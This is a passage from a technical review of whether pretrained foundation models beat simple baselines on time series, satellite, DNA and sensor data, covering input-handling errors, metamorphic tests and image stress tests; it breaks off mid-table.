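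Even full fine-tuning can go wrong when the new data look nothing like text, because the first training steps may distort the pretrained weights. Shen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Modal Fine-Tuning*, proposed a method called ORCA to prevent this. ORCA first adds an input layer that turns the new data into a sequence of embeddings of the right size. It trains that layer alone until the embeddings resemble those of a familiar data set, such as news text with tagged names. Only then does it fine-tune the whole network. The measure of resemblance uses labels as well as embeddings. For a new case with embedding x and label y, and a familiar one with x′ and y′, the distance is

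$$d = \left(d(x,x')^p + d(y,y')^p\right)^{1/p}$$

where the distance between two labels is the distance between the clouds of embeddings that carry them, and p is a fixed power. ORCA looks for the input layer that minimises the total distance after matching up the two data sets as cheaply as possible.

Shen and colleagues tested ORCA on ten tasks. Plain fine-tuning did worse than training from scratch on three of them: heart recordings, a satellite task and a DNA task. On the DNA task, where guessing gives an error of 0.5, the error was 0.51 with plain fine-tuning, 0.39 from scratch and 0.29 with ORCA. On heart recordings the errors were 0.44, 0.42 and 0.28. So plain fine-tuning of a text model on DNA may produce a useless model, and a more careful method can do much better. However, the main comparison doesn't test aligning the data and then training a network with random weights, so it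 can't show how much of ORCA's improvement comes from pretraining. Other networks without pretraining also did just as well as ORCA on these two tasks. One found by automated search had an error of 0.28 on the DNA task, and a hand-designed one had an error of 0.28 on heart recordings.

### The argument over forecasting

Several groups have built language models into systems that forecast sensor readings, electricity demand or traffic. A typical system cuts the past values into patches, embeds each patch, passes the embeddings through the language model and uses a simple output layer to produce the forecast.

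In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) built three simpler versions of each of three forecasting systems that use language models. One version had no language model, one replaced it with a single attention layer (which lets each patch draw on the others), and one replaced it with a single transformer block. They compared these versions with the original on 13 data sets using two measures of error, for 26 comparisons per system. A simpler version had the lowest error in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

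Those counts exaggerate the advantage of the simpler versions, because three of them compete against one original. If all four were equally good, a simpler version would come first about 19 or 20 times out of 26. OneFitsAll did better than the version with no language model 11 times and worse 13 times, with 2 ties. Having three competitors can't explain the result for Time-LLM, but the rerun of Time-LLM was less accurate than its published scores in 15 of 16 cases, and the simpler versions would not have beaten the published scores in every case.

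The difference in training time is harder to dispute, since Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train on a set of weather records and the simpler versions took about 2 minutes on average. Tan and colleagues also expected that if the language models made special use of the order of past readings, shuffling those readings would hurt them more than the simpler versions, but it did not. With only a tenth of the training data, the language model in Time-LLM gave no clear advantage, and CALF usually did worse than its simpler versions.

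A further test replaced CALF's pretrained weights with random ones. Fine-tuning from random weights gave the best result in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 for the original method. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the original method froze the pretrained weights and trained small low-rank corrections, while the random version trained the whole network.

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, object that such studies use small data sets and rarely test on unfamiliar ones. They trained forecasters built on GPT-2 on 55 data sets together, then tested them on held-out parts of 10 of these and on 7 data sets not used in training. In one of their two designs, where every weight could change, the text-pretrained network beat an identical but randomly initialized network on 7 of the 10 familiar data sets and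 5 of the 7 new ones. If each comparison were a coin flip, the pretrained network would win at least 12 of the 17 about 7% of the time, so the count alone is only suggestive. But some of the differences were large. On a new data set of wind readings, pretraining cut the squared error from 1.324 to 0.963.

In the other design, Qiu and colleagues froze the language model, and pretrained weights gave lower squared error than random weights on all 17 data sets. This comparison favors pretraining because a frozen network of random weights mostly scrambles its input. On most data sets, the random network did worse than having no language model at all. The version without a language model is therefore a better baseline, and the pretrained network beat it on 6 of the 10 familiar data sets and 6 of the 7 new ones. That fits the researchers' view that text pretraining matters most when the data change.

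Two studies by overlapping teams disagree about whether the advantage lasts. Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025), in *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, trained the text model T5 on a large collection of time series, starting from either its text weights or random ones, with three random seeds. The randomly initialized networks stopped improving early, while the pretrained ones kept improving. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, a newer text model. After 128 training steps, the pretrained network had an error of 49.5 on a standard score for probabilistic forecasts, against 151.8 for the randomly initialized one. By step 4,096 their errors were similar. The randomly initialized network needed about 6.8 times as many steps to reach a given error, so pretraining shortened training without improving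 the final forecasts.

The difference could come from the model, the data, the length of training or the tuning. In the T5 experiments, larger networks with random weights did worse than smaller ones. Riachi and colleagues attribute this to the greater training needs of large networks, but an unsuitable learning rate could produce the same pattern, as it did in 2021. Roger and colleagues used only one model and one seed, so their result doesn't settle the question either.

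They do offer evidence about why text might help. They fed passages of Wikipedia through the frozen text model and trained a single linear map to turn its internal state at each token into a number, so that each passage produced a curve. The map was fitted to make each curve resemble some real series from a bank of 10,000. The curves from 1,920 passages matched 686 different series, compared with only 54 when the network had random weights, so the text model apparently already represents patterns such as trends and sudden jumps. This is weak evidence that text helps with forecasting. When they used the best-matching curve to predict the second half of a series, its average error was 16% lower than that of repeating the last known value, but it was more accurate in only 37% of cases.

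*LOTUS* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests another kind of pretraining in a system that answers questions about sensor readings in words. It starts from text models and adds a first training phase in which the system predicts the next patch of a signal and answers questions about signals. Without that phase, average accuracy on six test sets fell from 55.2% to 43.5%. Removing only the signal prediction lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Training on sensor data clearly helped, but every version began from a text-pretrained model, so the experiment doesn't show whether pretraining on text helped.

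*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey from 2026, draws the general lesson.

 Taking out the language model while also changing the encoder, the preprocessing or the tuning budget, the survey points out, produces a different system and doesn't measure what language pretraining contributed. The designs above differ in just this respect:

| What the evaluator changes | What a difference in scores measures | Used by |
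|---|---|---|
| The starting weights, with every weight trainable | The effect of pretraining, if each version is well tuned | Rothermel and colleagues; Riachi and colleagues; Roger and colleagues; Qiu and colleagues in one design |
| The starting weights, with the network frozen | Pretrained weights against random ones that cannot improve | Lu and colleagues; Qiu and colleagues in the other design |
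| The language model, removed or replaced | Pretraining, network design and size together | Tan and colleagues |
| An added phase of training on signals | The effect of that phase on a text model | Do and colleagues |

### Models pretrained on their own kind of data

Most agencies would rather start from a model pretrained on satellite images or DNA than from a text model. They also care less about the effect of pretraining alone than about whether the finished model beats the best alternative they could build. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, using 18 tasks in genomics, 9 in satellite image classification and 28 in forecasting (seven data sets at four time horizons each). Three of them had also worked on ORCA, so the team was not hostile to pretraining.

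For DNA and satellite images, they built an automated pipeline called DASHA, which uses only data from the task at hand. It starts from standard convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the input. A search program chooses how many positions each layer's filter covers and how far apart they are, because a filter suited to photographs may be the wrong width for a DNA motif. A second program tunes the training settings. The pipeline then picks the network that performs best on validation data and trains it.

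The genomics tasks came from a public benchmark on gene regulation, RNA processing and chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. Xu and colleagues report these results, among others:

| Model | Weights | DNA bases in pretraining | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASHA | up to 10.5 million | none | 0.761 | 3.69 |
| Caduceus-PH | 1.9 million | 35 billion | 0.725 | 4.69 |
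| HyenaDNA-1K | 1.6 million | 3.2 billion | 0.708 | 6.92 |
| NT-Multispecies | 500 million | 174 billion | 0.700 | 3.81 |
| Wide ResNet, a standard network | 2.0 million | none | 0.694 | 6.83 |
| DNABERT-2 | 117 million | 32.5 billion | 0.680 | 6.88 |
| NT-1000G | 2.5 billion | 20.5 trillion | 0.656 | 7.00 |
| Enformer | 252 million | 4 billion | 0.569 | 11.86 |

DASHA has the best average score and the best average rank. Its average score is 0.036 above that of the highest-scoring foundation model, Caduceus-PH, but its average rank is barely better than that of NT-Multispecies, because much of its lead in score comes from the histone tasks. Xu and colleagues searched for a new network for each task but took the foundation models' scores from an earlier publication, and more tuning might have raised those scores. Even allowing for that, the results are poor evidence for scale, because an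 ordinary network with 2 million weights and no pretraining scored higher than one with 2.5 billion weights pretrained on 20.5 trillion bases.

The satellite results favour pretraining somewhat more. DASHA averaged 77.85, ahead of most of the foundation models but behind CROMA-Large (78.03) and both versions of DOFA (78.44 and 78.80). Larger versions of the foundation models consistently did better than smaller ones, which suggests they benefited from their pretraining images. Here Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the foundation models themselves and got lower scores than the published ones, so the true gap may be wider. All nine tasks involved labelling whole images rather than producing maps, which the flood agency needs.

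For forecasting they went back to autoregression, a method about a century old that predicts the next reading as a weighted sum of earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}_t = c + a_1 y_{t-1} + a_2 y_{t-2} + \dots + a_p y_{t-p}$$

Their pipeline, Auto-AR, first runs a statistical test to decide whether to model the readings or the changes between them. It then chooses p, the number of past readings, by minimising the Bayesian information criterion, k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of coefficients, n the number of observations and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The first term penalises each coefficient, so a larger p is chosen only if it improves the fit enough. Finally, Auto-AR fits the coefficients. Standard software had usually stopped at about five past readings, which gave autoregression a poor reputation. Auto-AR allows up to 512, so it has at most 513 coefficients.

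With that change, the average error fell to 0.551, compared with 0.896 for the standard automated package. The best foundation model, a small one called TTM, reached 0.538, about 2% lower than the tuned autoregression. The paper's introduction says that tuned autoregression matches or beats every open model, but in the paper's results TTM is ahead on three of four summary measures. It seems fairer to say that TTM was slightly more accurate than tuned autoregression, which is a tiny fraction of its size.

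Supporters of foundation models often argue that their advantage appears when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues tested this by cutting the training data to 20%. One foundation model beat the baseline in satellite imaging, one in forecasting and two in genomics. The ranking also changed in genomics, where the weakest of the three models tested became the best. A ranking made with 40,000 labelled images is therefore a poor guide for an agency that has only 400.

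These benchmarks mostly test models on data much like the training data, so they can't rule out that pretraining helps in a new region or on a new instrument. The experiments by Qiu and colleagues suggest looking for a benefit there.

### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

Biologists have had a similar dispute about models pretrained on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells. One promised use is to predict what happens to a cell when a researcher switches genes on or off, which could replace many experiments.

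Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with very simple rules. For pairs of genes, the rule added the effects of changing each gene alone. If activating gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 0.4 on a logarithmic scale and activating gene B lowers it by 0.1, the rule predicts a rise of 0.3 for the pair. The rule can't represent any interaction between A and B, which is what a biologist would want a model to find, yet none of the seven models predicted the results better. For genes not changed in the training data, the models did not consistently beat a linear model or even the average of the training responses.

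*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025), a reply from other researchers, disputes the metrics such studies use. Most genes hardly respond to any one change, so averaging the error over all genes can make an uninformative prediction look good. The reply finds that deep models do beat rules such as predicting the average response when the metrics are chosen to separate informative predictions from uninformative ones. Both findings can be true. A biologist looking for the few genes that respond strongly should give more weight to the reply, but would still want to see a model beat the additive rule on pairs of changes before relying on it to predict interactions.

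### Newer models

Time-series models have improved since the comparison by Xu and colleagues. Roger and colleagues included Chronos-2, a recent model pretrained on time series, as a reference in their experiments. When forecasting 64 steps ahead, its error on the probabilistic score was 102.4, which is 12% lower than the 116.6 for ARIMA, a classical method that extends autoregression. One step ahead, Chronos-2 was better on the probabilistic score (10.89 against 11.94), but ARIMA was better on an error scaled to each series (0.805 against 0.830). Roger and colleagues don't describe how carefully they tuned ARIMA, and Chronos-2 may have been pretrained on some of the public data. Even so, its lead at 64 steps is better evidence for pretraining than the 2% lead from 2024.

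Qiu and colleagues' forecasters also did well against other pretrained models. They were compared with Chronos, UniTS and Moirai, which were pretrained on time series, on seven unfamiliar data sets. On five of these, at least one of the two text-based versions had a lower squared error than all three models. But the version with the language model removed also beat all three models on three of the data sets, so training on 55 varied data sets seems to account for a good part of the success.

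Do and colleagues report that Lotus beat the best competing system of the same size by 2.7 to 3.5 points on average. The competitors were all language models too. The main comparison did not include a small network trained only on motion or sleep recordings, which would be the obvious alternative for a task such as recognising a sleep stage. Do and colleagues also tested whether Lotus uses the signal by setting the motion readings to zero. It still identified the right activity 32% of the time, against 12.5% for uniform guessing, so part of its score must come from the wording of the questions or the frequency of the answers.

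### How to run a fair baseline test

An agency can avoid most of these problems by deciding how to compare the models before anyone trains one. For flood maps, the procedure might be as follows.

1. Write down the intended use, the measure of success and the smallest improvement that would justify the extra cost. Set aside whole floods for the final test, including some from regions that supply no training data.

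2. Choose several baselines. One should be a trivial rule, such as marking last year's flooded area. Another should be the established method in the field, which for floods is a threshold on a water index computed from two bands. A third should be a conventional network trained from scratch, with its filter sizes tuned as in DASHA. To learn what pretraining itself adds, include the foundation model's own network with random starting weights and every weight trainable.

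3. Give each candidate the same tuning budget, counted in trials or computing hours. Search the learning rate separately for each one, over a range wide enough that the best value doesn't lie at either end. Use the same images, labels and corrections throughout, unless a model needs a different input, in which case record the difference.

4. Select one version of each candidate on validation floods, and only then open the test set. Picking the best of three baselines on the test data would favour the baselines, as it did in the forecasting comparison, and picking the best of three foundation models would favour those.

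5. Train each selected version at least three times with different random seeds, and repeat the whole comparison with a fifth of the labels. Report every run, along with the training time and the cost of producing a map.

6. Compare the candidates flood by flood. Two maps of the same flood share its weather and terrain, so the difference between their scores varies less than the scores themselves.

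Suppose the agency tests on 12 floods and the foundation model's IoU is higher by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06 between floods. The standard error is 0.06/√12, or about 0.017, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.07. The foundation model may therefore be clearly better or no better. If the average and the spread stayed the same, the agency would need about 18 floods for the interval to exclude zero, and more than that to show the gain exceeds the minimum it set in the first step. Until it has tested on enough floods, the cheaper model is the reasonable choice, provided it meets the acceptance criteria.

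## How input handling changes the result

A comparison that follows all six steps can still go wrong if one of the models gets its images in the wrong form. A network takes in a grid of numbers and cannot check what they represent. If the numbers are in the wrong order, unit or scale, the software usually raises no error, and the model returns a map that looks reasonable.

### Errors that raise no alarm

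In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) describe several input-handling errors in satellite imaging. A network's first layer applies its weights to colour channels by their order, so a model trained on red, green and blue in that order will treat blue as red if a data set stores blue first. One release of EuroSAT, a set of land-cover images, stores blue before red, while Fields of The World, a set of farm boundaries, stores red first. An evaluator who uses the same loading code for both will swap red and blue in one of them without noticing.

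Data sets also store values in different units. Sentinel-2 products hold reflectance, the share of sunlight the ground reflects, multiplied by 10,000 and rounded to a whole number. EuroSAT keeps these whole numbers, but other data sets store fractions between 0 and 1. A program normalizes the values before passing them to the model, usually by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If a band has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 400 in whole numbers, a pixel of 1,200 becomes (1,200 − 1,000)/400 = 0.5. Stored as a fraction, the same pixel is 0.12, and it also becomes 0.5 if the program uses the matching mean of 0.10 and standard deviation of 0.04. But if the program applies the whole-number statistics to the fractions, a dark pixel of 0.05 and a bright one of 0.30 both become about −2.50. The model then receives a nearly blank image but still produces a flood map.

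Normalizing radar data with the correct mean and standard deviation does not correct for a difference in scale. Sen1Floods11 stores the strength of the returning signal in decibels, while Kuro Siwo, another flood data set, stores it as linear power. Decibels are 10 times the base-10 logarithm of power, so powers of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 become −30, −20 and −10. These values are evenly spaced in decibels, but as powers the first two are much closer together than the last two. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation preserves relative spacing, so it cannot convert one scale to the other.

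A few bad values can also distort a whole data set. TreeSatAI, a set of images for identifying trees, marks missing radar pixels with −9999. The marker occurs in parts of only four samples, but including it raises the standard deviation of one radar channel from 3.6 to 105 decibels. Normalizing with the higher figure would shrink the variation among valid readings in that channel by a factor of about 29.

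### One procedure for 100 models

Lehmann and colleagues built geo-eval-harness, an open-source program that prepares the inputs and runs the tests in the same way for every model. They used it to test 100 models: 45 pretrained on satellite or aerial data, 53 pretrained on ordinary photographs and two with no pretraining. The tests included six classification data sets, where the model labels a whole image, and 14 segmentation data sets, where it labels every pixel. They did not run every model on every data set, and the main segmentation ranking covers 34 models.

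Each data set must include the sensor, standard name, central wavelength and statistics for every band. The harness then picks the bands a model needs by name and puts them in the model's order. Before applying any statistics from pretraining, it converts the values to the units those statistics use. It rejects runs with invalid settings.

People can still get the declarations wrong. Some releases of models and data don't state their units. In unclear cases, Lehmann and colleagues tried five kinds of normalization, kept the one with the best validation score and asked the developers. Although the team wrote its harness for this very purpose, fifteen developers who had trained the models reviewed the work and found mistakes in how the harness prepared inputs or extracted features for several models.

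The team then varied one choice at a time:

| Change | Average effect on score, in points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe instead of nearest-neighbour probe | +15.3 | −4.3 to +37.0 |
| Normalizing with pretraining statistics instead of the data set's own | +1.8 | −14.7 to +37.5 |
| Tuning the linear probe's penalty on large weights instead of using the default | +1.6 | −0.8 to +7.8 |
| LoRA instead of a frozen encoder, in segmentation | +1.4 | −1.4 to +7.1 |

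Both kinds of normalization in the table are defensible, and the choice makes little difference on average but a large difference for some models. One version of SatlasNet, a satellite model, scored 59.4 on a set of aerial images when normalized with the data set's statistics and 80.4 with the model's own. Other models did worse with their own statistics, so no single rule suits every model. Lehmann and colleagues also cite earlier work in which resizing and normalization alone added 11 points on EuroSAT and 32 on another data set. Such differences help explain why published scores for the same model often disagree.

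The choice of probe changed the order of the models as well as their scores. A nearest-neighbour probe finds the five training images with the most similar embeddings and takes a vote among their labels. It uses the embedding as it is, whereas a linear probe learns how much weight to give each number in it. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.60, which means the two probes ordered about one in five pairs of models differently. Panopticon, a satellite model, had an average rank of 5.9 with the nearest-neighbour probe and 13.1 with the linear one. SwinV2-L, a model trained on photographs, went from 32.8 to 15.8.

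These effects are large compared with the differences between good models. In classification from colour images, the average scores of the top five models were within 1.2 points of each other. When any two of the top ten were compared on a single data set, their 95% confidence intervals overlapped 73% of the time. A paired comparison might still separate them, because they all labelled the same images. The intervals also leave out the variation that would come from different training data. But a half-point lead in such a table is no reason to choose one model over another.

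### Photographs or satellite images

After controlling the inputs, Lehmann and colleagues found that whether a model for satellite images needs to learn from satellite images depends on the bands. Of the ten best models in the segmentation ranking, seven had learned from photographs, one was a version of the general-purpose image model DINOv3 trained on satellite images, and only two were satellite foundation models in the usual sense. On four sets of detailed aerial and satellite images, the best satellite foundation model scored 1.5 to 4.0 points below the best model trained on photographs.

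Satellite foundation models did better when the images had many bands. Sen1Floods11 has optical and radar versions of the same floods. On the optical version, with LoRA, the satellite model OlmoEarth v1.2 base reached an IoU of 88.8, averaged over water and dry land, and the largest photograph-trained DINOv3 reached 76.3. But OlmoEarth used all the bands it supports, while DINOv3 had only red, green and blue. On the radar version, OlmoEarth scored 81.1, DINOv3 scored 79.7, and SwinV2-L, also trained on photographs, scored 81.2.

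Much of the 12.5-point gap on the optical images therefore probably comes from the extra bands. The classification results support this. The newer OlmoEarth v1.3 base ranked 51.7 on average among 100 models when all of them used colour images, but 3.8 among 85 when they used every band. Of 53 models trained on photographs, 49 scored lower when bands were added, with a median loss of 2 points. Pretraining on satellite data seems to help most by letting a model use bands that a photograph doesn't have.

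A flood agency could still try giving a photograph-trained model three better-chosen bands, such as the red and infrared bands that Shibli and colleagues gave DINOv3 for wildfires. The flood comparison did not include this option.

*GEO-Bench-2* (2025) found the same split, with photograph-trained models ahead on high-resolution images and satellite-trained ones ahead on multispectral tasks such as farming and disaster response. The two teams share members, so this support is not fully independent. One exception is TreeSatAI with all bands, where a baseline of random filters with no pretraining scored 64.2, close to TerraMind's 64.6 and above Prithvi's 60.6.

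A small gain in accuracy can also require much more computation. On SpaceNet2, a set of detailed images for mapping buildings, the best frozen model scored 0.9 points more than the smallest DINOv3 model in the study but needed 5.9 times as much computation. Lehmann and colleagues estimate that processing a million square kilometres, about a tenth of the United States, would take the best model 10.6 days on one graphics processor and the DINOv3 model 1.8 days. They assume the same processing speed for every model and leave out the time to load images, so real times will differ. Across the 34 ranked models, the amount of computation had almost no relation to rank (a correlation of −0.11).

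Enlarging input images from 224 to 512 pixels a side raised scores on LoveDA, a land-cover data set, by an average of 3 points, but the model had to process about five times as many pixels.

### The same errors in DNA

Order matters for DNA data as it does for image bands. Software usually codes each base as four numbers, with a 1 in that base's position and 0s elsewhere. The Flatiron Institute's *selene_sdk.sequences*, a software module for DNA models, uses the order A, C, G, T unless the user sets another. A model trained with that order would treat every C as a G if new data came in the order A, G, C, T. Tools can also differ in how they code unknown bases. TensorFlow's *tfio.genome.sequences_to_onehot* turns any unrecognised character into four 1s, as if all four bases were present. A model whose developers coded unknown bases as four 0s was not trained on that pattern.

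Positions are a bigger source of error. A file of genetic variants usually gives each variant's position on a chromosome, which depends on the version of the reference genome. In *Genome build information is an essential part of genomic track files*, Kanduri, Domanska and colleagues (2017) cut the older human version, hg19, into about 3.1 million segments of 1,000 bases and looked up each one in the newer version, hg38. Only 18,696 segments, fewer than 1%, had the same position in both, and about 89% had moved by more than 30,000 bases. They also checked 26,503 files from ENCODE, a public archive of genome measurements. None gave the genome version in its name or header, although the archive recorded it separately.

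One of the main variants in *Novel functional insights into ischemic stroke biology provided by the first genome-wide association study of stroke in indigenous Africans* is at position 151,396,081 on chromosome 3 in the older version of the human reference genome and 151,678,293 in the newer one. Annotation software placed the variant inside a gene with one version and between genes with the other. *Re-Analysis on GRCh38 with the MANE Select Transcript Resolves Previously Undetected Biallelic ODAD4 Variants in Primary Ciliary Dyskinesia* reports that both versions are still in clinical use, partly because laboratories built and validated their systems on the older one.

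Current models don't necessarily detect when a position comes from the wrong version of the reference genome. AlphaGenome predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity, and for human DNA it supports only the hg38 version. According to Google DeepMind's *FAQs* for the model, the reference base a user enters need not match the base in the reference genome. This lets researchers study unusual sequences, but a variant entered with its position in the older hg19 version can get a prediction for the wrong piece of DNA. The software also numbers positions from 0 for stretches of DNA and from 1 for single variants, so a script that confuses the two can be off by one base.

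A laboratory can check for both problems by looking up the normal base at each variant's position and comparing it with the one listed for that variant. At a wrong position, the two match by chance only about one time in four, so ten variants would all match about once in a million.

Tokenization, the way a model cuts DNA into pieces, can also affect the result. *PathoLM* (2024) describes the Nucleotide Transformer's tokenizer as working from left to right, taking six letters at a time where it can and single letters otherwise. It cuts ATGGCATTCGAA into ATGGCA and TTCGAA. Removing the first A changes the pieces to TGGCAT, T, C, G, A and A, none of which appeared before. *DNABERT-2* (2023) gives this sensitivity to small shifts as one reason to use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary of common fragments of different lengths.

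No method is best throughout. In *GENEB* (2026), which compares genomic models, byte-pair encoding beat fixed-length pieces by 0.032 in the one matched comparison across many species. Single letters beat byte-pair encoding by 0.033 and 0.038 in two comparisons on human DNA. (The score is a correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.)

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, changed one base at a time along part of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, and measured how far each model's embedding moved. The embeddings moved thousands of times as far in two models that split DNA into multi-letter pieces as in two that use single letters. Raju attributes the gap to tokenization, but the models also differ in design, size and training data. No model's embedding moved unusually far at the one mutation in the test known to cause disease.

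### Sensor readings

There seems to be no study of sensor models on the scale of geo-eval-harness, but an example shows how the same errors would arise. Suppose a model takes 200 readings at a time from a wristband and was trained on data from devices that record 100 readings per second, so each input covers two seconds. If a new device records 50 per second, 200 readings cover four seconds. A person walking at two steps a second takes eight steps in that time, but the model would process these as eight steps in two seconds, or four steps a second, which is faster than most people run.

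Acceleration may come in metres per second squared or in multiples of gravity, which differ by a factor of 9.8. If a program closes a gap in the readings by joining the two ends, later movements seem to happen sooner than they did. If it fills the gap with zeros, the wristband appears to be in free fall, because a device at rest registers the pull of gravity. A firmware update could change the smoothing or range of the readings without changing the file format, so an evaluator should record the firmware version along with the sampling rate and units.

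### Metamorphic tests

An agency can catch many of these errors without labels. In a metamorphic test, the tester runs the model on an input, changes the input in a way whose correct effect on the output is known, and runs the model again. If the output doesn't show that effect, the test has found an error. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes this as a way to test software when no correct answers are available, but warns that writing the changes takes a lot of work when inputs vary widely.

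The two strands of DNA pair A with T and C with G, and they run in opposite directions. Replacing each letter of ATGGCATTC with its partner gives TACCGTAAG, and reversing the order gives the opposite strand, GAATGCCAT. Both strands describe the same piece of DNA, so a model that predicts whether it contains a promoter, the region where a cell starts copying a gene, should give the same answer for both.

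Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.81 for the first sequence and 0.38 for the second. With a threshold of 0.5, it has answered both yes and no to the same question, so one answer must be wrong. If this happens for a share F of sequences, the error rate over both strands is at least F/2, or 6% when F is 12%. We can't use unlabelled data to guarantee a low error rate in a new domain, as the earlier section on theory showed, but here we can use them to prove that the error rate is not low.

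In *Reverse-Complement Consistency for DNA Language Models*, Ma (2025) tested whether three models predicted the same class from either strand of a DNA sequence, using 18 classification tasks. Even though the opposite strand was used half of the time during fine-tuning, the predicted class changed for 4% to 15% of sequences, depending on the model and the type of task. Ma also tried a training penalty for disagreement between strands. Compared with the simpler method, the penalty reduced the share of changed answers in only 6 of 12 comparisons, but raised an accuracy score in all 12. Because accuracy can improve when agreement does not, a tester should measure both.

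A tester who gives a model the opposite strand of a DNA sequence has to know how the output should change. Some models predict activity at each position on each strand, and AlphaGenome labels its outputs as forward, reverse or unstranded. Suppose a model divides a sequence into four parts and predicts activity of 5, 1, 0, 0 on the forward strand and 0, 0, 2, 0 on the reverse strand. For the opposite-strand input, the correct forward output is the old reverse output read backwards (0, 2, 0, 0), and the correct reverse output is the old forward output read backwards (0, 0, 1, 5). A tester who compares the numbers without swapping and reversing them will wrongly report a fault.

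For some tasks, a model's answer should change when it is given a sequence's reverse complement. Ma trained models on one such task, telling which strand a sequence came from. A perfect model would change its answer every time. Ordinary fine-tuned models changed it for 63% to 85% of sequences, and forcing the two answers to agree made all three models less accurate.

A DNA model can pass a test of whether its predictions for the two strands match without having learned anything useful. For example, a model that calls every sequence a promoter always passes. *Caduceus* (2024) describes a model whose design makes its predictions for the two strands match, so it passes whether or not they are right.

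Raju found a less obvious case in Evo 2, a model with 7 billion weights. Raju tested whether the distances between the embeddings of different sequences stayed in the same order after switching to the opposite strand. The agreement was 0.879 for real human DNA and 0.139 for synthetic DNA. Raju then shuffled the real DNA, keeping the number of each pair of neighbouring bases in every sequence but otherwise randomising the order. Agreement for the shuffled DNA was still 97% of the way from the synthetic value to the real one. Evo 2 apparently did well on real DNA because of the mix of bases in each sequence, without having learned that the strands are equivalent.

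The method also works for sensor data. If a forecaster's developers say it works in any unit, and it predicts 20 °C from a record in Celsius, it should predict 68 °F from the same record in Fahrenheit. *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019) applied 19 such rules to a forecasting program already in use. The rules exposed 8 problems, although the program had passed the usual training and validation. They also detected 29 of 44 faults planted in a reference version.

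To test a flood-mapping model, an agency could save the same image as whole numbers, as fractions, and with the bands in a different order, declaring the format correctly each time. The resulting maps should match apart from tiny rounding differences. Flipping the image left to right should flip the map, but most networks will change a few pixels near the water's edge, so the agency needs to decide beforehand how much difference to accept. Tests with cloud, noise or blur are harder to judge because these can hide the water, and the correct map may be unknown.

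Another useful test is to switch the red and blue bands without declaring the swap. If the map doesn't change at all, either the model ignores those bands or the program has put them back in order, and the agency should find out which.

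## Stress tests on satellite and medical images

A stress test measures how a model's results change as the images get worse. Images in real use often contain less information than benchmark images, because cloud hides the ground or a scanner blurs a tissue slide. Testers usually start with good labelled images and damage them artificially, so they still know the right answers. Unlike flipping an image or reordering its bands, this damage removes information.

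### Building the test

The tester picks a physical cause of damage that the model is likely to meet and writes a program that imitates it in graded steps. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested satellite-image encoders with three such causes, each at five severities. (Lehmann also led the work on geo-eval-harness.) Artificial cloud and shadow covered about 20% of the pixels at severity 1 and all of them at severity 5. Motion blur replaced each pixel with the average of a horizontal strip, 3 pixels wide at severity 1 and 21 at severity 5. For sensor noise, the program computed

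$$\tilde{x} = \frac{\text{Poisson}(\eta x)}{\eta} + \sigma\varepsilon$$

where x is the original brightness and ε is a random number from a normal distribution. The first term imitates the randomness of light, which reaches a detector in countable packets, and the second imitates noise in the electronics. For a brightness of 100, the first term has a standard deviation of 10 when η is 1 and 20 when η is 0.25. Higher severities use a smaller η and a larger σ.

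The program has to damage the raw pixel values before it normalizes them. Take the band from the earlier example, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 400. A half-transparent cloud might raise a dark water pixel from 200 to 2,600. After normalization, that pixel becomes (2,600 − 1,000)/400 = 4, far above most values in the training images. A deployed model would receive the same extreme value, because its program has only the training statistics to normalize with. If the tester normalized the cloudy image with its own mean and standard deviation, the test would miss much of the cloud's effect.

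Lehmann and colleagues froze each encoder, trained a probe on undamaged images and never retrained it, so only the test images varied. They then measured accuracy and calibration at each severity of damage and checked whether the models' ranking stayed the same.

Not every data set suits such a test. One of their data sets is for detecting clouds, so adding cloud would have changed the right answers, and they left cloud out of all their segmentation tests. They also dropped SpaceNet7, where buildings are only a few pixels wide and the score mostly reflected how well models recognised the background. All 15 encoders they tried on it scored within 0.03 IoU of each other, and their order barely changed under light noise, but this was not good evidence of stability.

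### Cloud, noise and blur

The study covers 16 encoders: eight pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and a baseline of random filters. Lehmann and colleagues used four classification data sets and five segmentation data sets. The classification results, averaged over the four data sets, were:

| Condition | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite-trained | ECE, photograph-trained |
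|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

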